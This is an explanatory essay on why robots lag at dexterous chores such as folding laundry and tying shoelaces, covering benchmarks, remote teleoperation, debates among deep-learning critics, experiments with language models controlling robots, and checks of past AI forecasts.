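Folding is only part of doing the laundry. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), by the engineer Wai-keung Fung, points out that no robot could reliably do the whole job, from sorting and washing the clothes to hanging and ironing them.

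Figure's test, published in September, covered three chores in 30 rented homes around San Francisco: clearing toys from a living room, making a bed and folding towels. Its new model, Helix 2.5, had learned these chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, partly finished work earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. A policy trained on the same task data without pretraining succeeded in 9 per cent. Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 67 per cent of trials with beds and 40 per cent with toys.

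The gap between 56 and 99 per cent is partly due to what each company counted as one task. Sunday counted single garments, while Figure counted a whole room of 13 to 15 toys and recorded a failure if one toy was left behind. If success with one toy didn't affect success with the others, a rate of 94 per cent per toy would produce 40 per cent per room. By the same arithmetic, Sunday's 99.1 per cent would fall to 88 per cent if it counted garments in batches of 14.

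Figure's robot still failed about seven times as often per object. Its task was harder in some ways, because it had to walk around an unfamiliar room on two legs and find the toys before picking them up. It could also correct some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes it missing the last toy in one room and trying again from a different angle. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

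Some people in the industry said Helix 2.5 does not generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too strong. The test used 30 new homes and objects the robot had never handled, and the jump from 9 to 56 per cent is hard to explain without some transfer. Figure's previous model needed data from the place where it would work, and Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as much task data and none from the new homes. But the test involved no new chores, so it can't show whether a robot that makes beds could work out how to tie a shoe.

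Robots remain much less dependable at tying knots than at folding. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the July 2026 model tied a trash bag in 44 per cent of attempts, and a trash bag is far easier to see and grip than a lace.

### Remote human help

Some products on sale get round these limits by having a person do part of the work. The clearest example is Neo, 1X's home humanoid, which Rivière and Denain list at $20,000, or $500 a month. DeGeurin reports that when Neo attempts laundry and other chores, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset may be controlling it remotely. Loki Robotics, whose machines clean offices and campuses in eight-hour shifts, also told Rivière and Denain that many unusual situations had required remote control.

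There is nothing wrong with remote operation if the customer knows about it. The operator can get the robot out of an unfamiliar situation, and the recording can become a training example. But a chore that a person completed by remote control doesn't count towards the policy's success rate, and a buyer watching the robot may not be able to tell whether a person is controlling it.

The most useful number would be how many minutes of human control a robot needs in each hour of work. If it needs 12 minutes, one operator can look after five robots at most, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. If it needs three minutes, the limit is 20 robots. A robot that needs constant human control saves no labour, though the operator can work from somewhere else.

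The published success rates suggest that products could differ widely in reliability. Sunday's robot failed seven times in roughly 30 hours of folding, or about once every four hours, so one person could supervise many such robots. At Figure's rate in unfamiliar homes, somebody would have to finish almost half of the chores.

A robot with a narrower job needs less help. Isaac 0, made by the San Francisco company Weave Robotics, stays in one place and only folds laundry. It takes 30 to 90 minutes per load, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). Gatsby, by contrast, began offering apartment cleaning by humanoid robots in San Francisco in May 2026, at $150 per apartment. Because Gatsby sells a clean apartment instead of a robot, it can send people to do whatever the robot can't, so readers can infer very little from the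 price about how much of the cleaning the robot does by itself.

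## What the gap implied about the future of AI

In 2019 it was tempting to treat the shoelace as evidence about AI in general. The argument goes like this:

1. Robots that use deep learning fail at things young children can do.
2. Deep learning must therefore lack something basic to intelligence.
3. AI that could do most of people's intellectual work must therefore be far off.

The observation about robots was fair at the time, but the conclusion drawn from it also assumes that whatever stops a robot from tying a shoe would stop software from writing a program or proving a theorem. The most careful critics of deep learning argued directly about reasoning and didn't rely on that assumption, so later progress in reasoning tests their claims.

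### The case that something was missing

Gary Marcus argued in a Nautilus essay in late 2018 that deep learning was "a terrific tool" for perceptual classification, such as recognising syllables or objects, but the wrong tool for thinking in general. About a year later, he criticised OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand.

One of Marcus's examples was algebra. Someone who has learned the rule x = y + 2 can apply it to any value of y, including one they have never seen. A conventional program can do this too, because it stores y as a symbol and performs the same operation on any value. The neural networks Marcus had studied in the 1990s needed many examples just to approximate such a rule. He therefore expected deep learning to keep improving at labelling things but to struggle with reasoning and language until researchers combined it with symbols. He also pointed out that most tasks offer less complete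 information than Go, and this is true of tying a shoe.

This is a better argument than the one based on clumsy robots because it concerns a specific missing ability and can be used to predict where problems will appear.

### Sutton and Brooks in March 2019

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning, drew almost the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, then progress levelled off, and eventually a simpler method that used far more computation overtook these programs.

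The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving, while a researcher's knowledge of the problem stays about the same. He thought two methods, search and learning, could keep scaling this way. He advised against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries".

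Rodney Brooks published his reply, *A Better Lesson*, six days later. He argued that people were still supplying knowledge, but in a different part of the work. Image networks succeeded partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also had to choose each network's structure and prepare its training data. One network had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks thought that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach a network about colour would be just another way of putting in the knowledge by hand.

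Brooks also objected to how much data, computing and electricity the approach required. A data set might contain billions of examples of something a person could learn from a handful. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He wanted researchers to count everything a method uses, including human ingenuity.

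The history of robots tying shoelaces supports parts of both essays. Sutton's argument applies best where a computer can use computation to generate its own experience, as it does when it plays Go against itself. In 2019 nobody had a simulator good enough for a robot to learn to tie laces that way. Later, a policy trained on demonstrations people had recorded tied real bows without anyone writing down how a bow works, much as Sutton would have expected.

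Brooks was right about the human effort. The 2024 shoe-tying policy depended on 35 operators and a written protocol. ByteDance's lace-threading robot is an even clearer example, because its success rate rose when the team mirrored its data from left to right. Mirroring relies on symmetry, one of the things Sutton said researchers should not build in. He accepted that such knowledge helps in the short term, so a single result doesn't refute him, but the short term matters most to someone trying to get a robot to work this year.

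Brooks was less accurate about AI in general. He called the reliance on huge data sets and computing budgets "not a sustainable model" for further progress, but AI then made enormous progress by relying on them.

### What happened to reasoning

The clearest test of the idea that deep learning lacked something basic comes from François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras blog, he wrote that deep learning could not master programming, scientific reasoning or long-term planning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He imagined a data set of millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it. Even with this data, he said, nobody could train a model to read a new description and produce the code.

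Chollet reasoned that each layer of a network transforms its inputs smoothly, so the whole network is one long, smooth transformation, which he compared to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Such a network can learn to turn inputs into outputs if it has examples close to every case it will be given. He called this local generalisation. But most programs don't work smoothly. Changing one number in a list can abruptly change its sorted order, and Chollet said that even sorting was tremendously difficult for a network to learn. He argued that people, by contrast, are capable of "extreme generalization", the ability to handle new situations with little or no new data.

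Language models now routinely write software from plain descriptions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also helped solve open problems that mathematicians had long worked on.

One could defend Chollet by pointing out that these models don't produce an answer in a single pass. They write out intermediate steps, read them back and run programs, so a smooth transformation becomes one part of a loop that can follow a procedure. He had recommended moving towards reasoning and programs, and in a sense the field did. But the loop still relies on a deep network trained on large amounts of data, and he had claimed that no amount of data would be enough.

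ARC-AGI-3 tests extreme generalisation with unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle worlds that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model described each world as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening.

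Marcus could fairly say that this looks a lot like manipulating symbols. He had always accepted that a neural network might carry out symbolic operations internally, and he objected to networks without such a mechanism. But he seems to have been wrong about how networks would acquire this ability. He thought researchers would have to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, whereas much of this skill emerged from training.

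The same model was often very poor at physical tasks. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Without STRING's special procedure, it failed every attempt to tie a shoelace. A model could therefore do research-level mathematics while being worse than a toddler at a shape puzzle, so weakness in one area did not predict weakness in the other.

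Bayes' rule shows how little evidence the shoelace provided. It says that

new odds = old odds × P(failure if powerful AI is far off) / P(failure if it is near)

Suppose someone in 2019 thought powerful AI was equally likely to be near or far off. Nobody had recorded much data about laces, so robots would probably fail to tie them either way, perhaps with a probability of 0.98 if powerful AI was far off and 0.90 if it was near. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.09, so the failure would raise the chance that powerful AI was far off only from 50 to 52 per cent. It would be stronger evidence if there were a reason to expect dexterity to arrive before, or together with, good reasoning. AI did not develop in that order, but children roughly do, which may be why the argument felt convincing.

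### Evolution or missing data

Physical Intelligence, whose robot did most of Benjie Holson's household challenges, offered two explanations for this uneven progress in its December 2025 post. One is Moravec's evolutionary account. The other is that the web has little information about physical skill, since nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan.

The two explanations often predict the same thing, so the useful cases are the ones where they differ.

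| Skill | If evolution explains it | If scarce data explains it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: recent, much written about | Easy for AI | Easy for AI | Rapid progress |
| Recognising objects: ancient, many labelled pictures | Hard | Easy | Deep learning's first big success |
| Grasping and moving objects: ancient, few recordings | Hard | Hard until people record it | Slow, then faster as robot data grew |
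| Tying a bow: recent, few recordings | Fairly easy | Hard until people record it | First learned success in 2024, from 5,133 demonstrations |

Object recognition is the best evidence for the data explanation. Tying a bow is weaker evidence, because someone who favours the evolutionary explanation can reply that it depends on finger control that is millions of years old.

The explanations are also connected. Evolution made physical skills automatic, which makes them hard to describe and so hard to write down. Evolution may therefore be a large part of the reason the data was missing. The practical question is whether recording the data fixes the problem. So far it has helped a great deal, and Physical Intelligence found that performance was worse when it left out the robot pretraining.

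But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. A child learns to tie a shoe from far fewer than 5,133 demonstrations, which fits Brooks's objection about handfuls of examples. The child needs fewer partly because of years already spent handling things, on top of whatever evolution supplied. Robot pretraining seems to provide a crude version of that head start.

The data explanation also has to include data that computers can make themselves. AI has gone beyond the mathematics that was on the web, probably in part because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can practise millions of times and have each attempt checked. Models can practise Go in the same way, but not tying real laces.

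### Language models at the controls

If robots mainly lack data about movement, a model that excels at mathematics should still be clumsy when it controls an arm. If they mainly lack understanding, better language models should quickly lead to better robots. Researchers ran many experiments on this question in 2026.

Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the idea of using language models in robots is older than ChatGPT. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with getting a rag. Other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be harder. The following year, Google trained an existing model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Its largest version could issue only one to three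 commands a second. GPT-6 Astra attracted attention in September 2026 because it could choose gripper positions without a separate robot model.

Results depend heavily on which controls the model has. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with several language models, a simulated arm, and simulated and real walking robots. When the models moved the arm themselves, step by step, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers had to pause the simulator while the models generated commands. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is at least 200 times too slow.

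The language models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a pretrained vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Yet on familiar tasks every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overruled good movements. Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the tests, solved a significant share of them.

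Giving the models more time to reason made little difference in most cases and sometimes made them worse. But a simple cursor, which a model could place on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was, raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. The models needed to know more precisely where things were. Reasoning, where language models have improved most, doesn't seem to have held them back. In one test with a real four-legged robot, the model Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until the researchers stopped it.

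Newer models do much better. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested models' control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and lighting. Over ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

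GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 per cent of episodes on average, but its results varied widely by task. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and like every other model it always walked the robot to its goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine. Unlike clothes and laces, the piano and abacus have parts that stay in place and move in one direction.

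Sometimes the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on another simulated benchmark, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. In the same tests, four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the best robot policy at general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring.

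Real robots have also got better at handling soft objects. The company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot by running each of 16 tasks 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The new model was the first in these tests to tie a knot in a rope, and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The robot had no sense of touch, and the model still took about ten seconds on average to choose each set of movements.

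It is hard to tell whether general intelligence produced these gains. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, rates models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares these ratings with coding skill for 21 language models. Models that code better usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which makes sense because many of them control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which gives it about nine times the predicted odds of beating a rival.

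| Change of model | Average coding percentile | Robot rating | Odds of beating a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 | about 6 times as high |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 | about 1.5 times as high |

Gemini's coding improved much more than its robot control. Playground suggests that some laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but notes that public results can't establish this. If they have, the newest results support the data explanation. If the gains came without much robot data, that explanation would need some revision, because the models would have learned physical skill mostly from other sources.

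Roboticists disagree about whether one large model could control a whole robot. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one to do both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra would not take over everything, because it reacts slowly and is too big to run on board a robot, which needs a local model in case the internet connection fails. Brooks's old point about total cost also applies. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's index, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

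### Forecasts and what happened

Some AI forecasts that gave dates are now old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019 that asked about folding laundry. Holson gave his forecasts in an interview with Scientific American.

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
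|---|---|---|
| AI writes high-school essays better than people by 2026 | 2017 survey | Language models could write good school essays several years early |
| AI drives trucks better than people by 2027 | 2017 survey | Not yet due |
| AI outperforms people in retail work by 2031 | 2017 survey | Not yet due |
| 55 per cent chance that AI can fold laundry within 10 years, 92 per cent within 20 | 2019 survey | Robots fold most types of clothes in unfamiliar homes, but slowly |
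| Home robots at least 15 years away | Holson, before his challenges | He now says at least six |

The laundry forecast looks good, particularly since only 16 people answered that question. Sunday's robot was folding clothes reliably in new homes three years before the first deadline. But the respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers between 27 and 90 per cent.

The survey's respondents evidently did not expect physical tasks to lag far behind language and art, even though Moravec's paradox was more than 30 years old. They thought AI was slightly more likely to fold laundry within ten years than to translate at human level (50 per cent), and much more likely to do so than to produce a Top 40 song (28 per cent). They gave it a 58 per cent chance of assembling LEGO in the same period.

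Holson changed his mind because he had expected even a demonstration of useful work in a home to take much longer. His new estimate is still cautious. He points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. If home robots took as long to go from the demonstrations of December 2025 to a dependable product, they would arrive in about 2040. His estimate of "at least six" years means they could arrive as early as 2032, in less than half the time driverless cars took.

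In his September 2025 essay, Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids would do people's manual jobs as cheaply and as well within decades, while others were predicting it in two years. He expected plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thought they would look like neither people nor the humanoids of 2025. None of these dates has passed, so his forecasts are harder to judge. The essay also used Holson's challenges to illustrate how far robots had to go, and a robot did most of them within three months. Brooks had put no date on the challenges, and the robot was not a humanoid, so this was not a failed forecast, but it should make his longer-term scepticism somewhat less convincing.

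Brooks has graded his predictions in public every January since he published the first set in 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him. In mid-2026 he dropped the long tables of 2018 predictions from these updates. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that fewer dates were left to check and many things had gone in directions nobody expected. His replacement predictions, from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, run until January 2036, and one is about humanoids.

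Playground has made a forecast that can be checked much sooner. If progress continues at the pace of the last three months, the best system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks by November 2027. At the slower pace of the last two years, it will complete about a quarter. Three months is a very short period to extrapolate from, but the two figures are so far apart that it should be clear within a year which was closer.

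### Which forecasts depend on hands

Some of the most consequential forecasts concern when AI will be able to do AI research. This work consists of reading papers, writing code, running it in data centres and interpreting the results. None of it requires physical dexterity, so whether a robot can tie a shoe is almost irrelevant to these forecasts. A forecaster should look at how well models handle long programming projects, how well they judge which experiments to run, and how much computing power is available.

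Language models can do some of the research that might lead to a humanoid that stands up, even if they can't make one stand by moving its joints themselves. In a small example from Anthropic's robot experiments, Berman and colleagues gave models a graphics processor and four hours to train a controller for a legged robot. The models designed the rewards, the training environment and the network, and the best of them consistently produced competent controllers.

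Research depends on the physical world for chips, electricity and buildings. People and specialised machines already produce these, so a shortage could slow automated research but wouldn't prevent research from being automated. Progress may even go mainly in the other direction, with AI researchers helping to build better robots. Williams expects roboticists to use models like Astra to create simulations and training data. Testing would still take time, because a laboratory has to run real trials to find out whether a robot is reliable, and a faster researcher can't speed up the physical events in those trials.

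A sensible forecast of when all jobs will be automated has to consider how quickly robot hands will improve, because those jobs include plumbing and nursing. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but put the same odds on all jobs being automated within 120 years. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Perhaps the respondents expected employers to adopt such machines slowly, or perhaps the wording of the question strongly affected their answers.

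Many jobs combine desk work with manual work, and the manual part limits how much AI software alone can speed them up. If a share h of the working time needs hands, and AI makes the rest k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose an electrician spends 40 per cent of the day on manual work and the rest on planning and paperwork. If AI made the planning and paperwork ten times faster, the day's work would go 2.2 times as fast. Even if they took no time at all, the work would go at most 2.5 times as fast until a robot could help with the wiring.

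The largest claims about the physical economy depend almost entirely on dexterity. Tesla's chief executive has said the company's humanoid could generate $30 trillion in revenue, and Brooks notes that even people building humanoids agree the robots need nearly human dexterity to be worthwhile. Epoch AI collects the kind of evidence needed to judge such claims, covering reliability, speed, cost and whether skills transfer to new places. Safety matters as well. Holson told Scientific American that a humanoid has to move its legs very fast and hard to catch itself when it falls, which is dangerous for anyone nearby, and he would rather see arms on a wheeled base.

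Some physical jobs need little dexterity. A computer can control a truck's steering and brakes directly, so the survey's 2027 date for truck driving doesn't depend on robot hands, although someone may still have to strap down the load.
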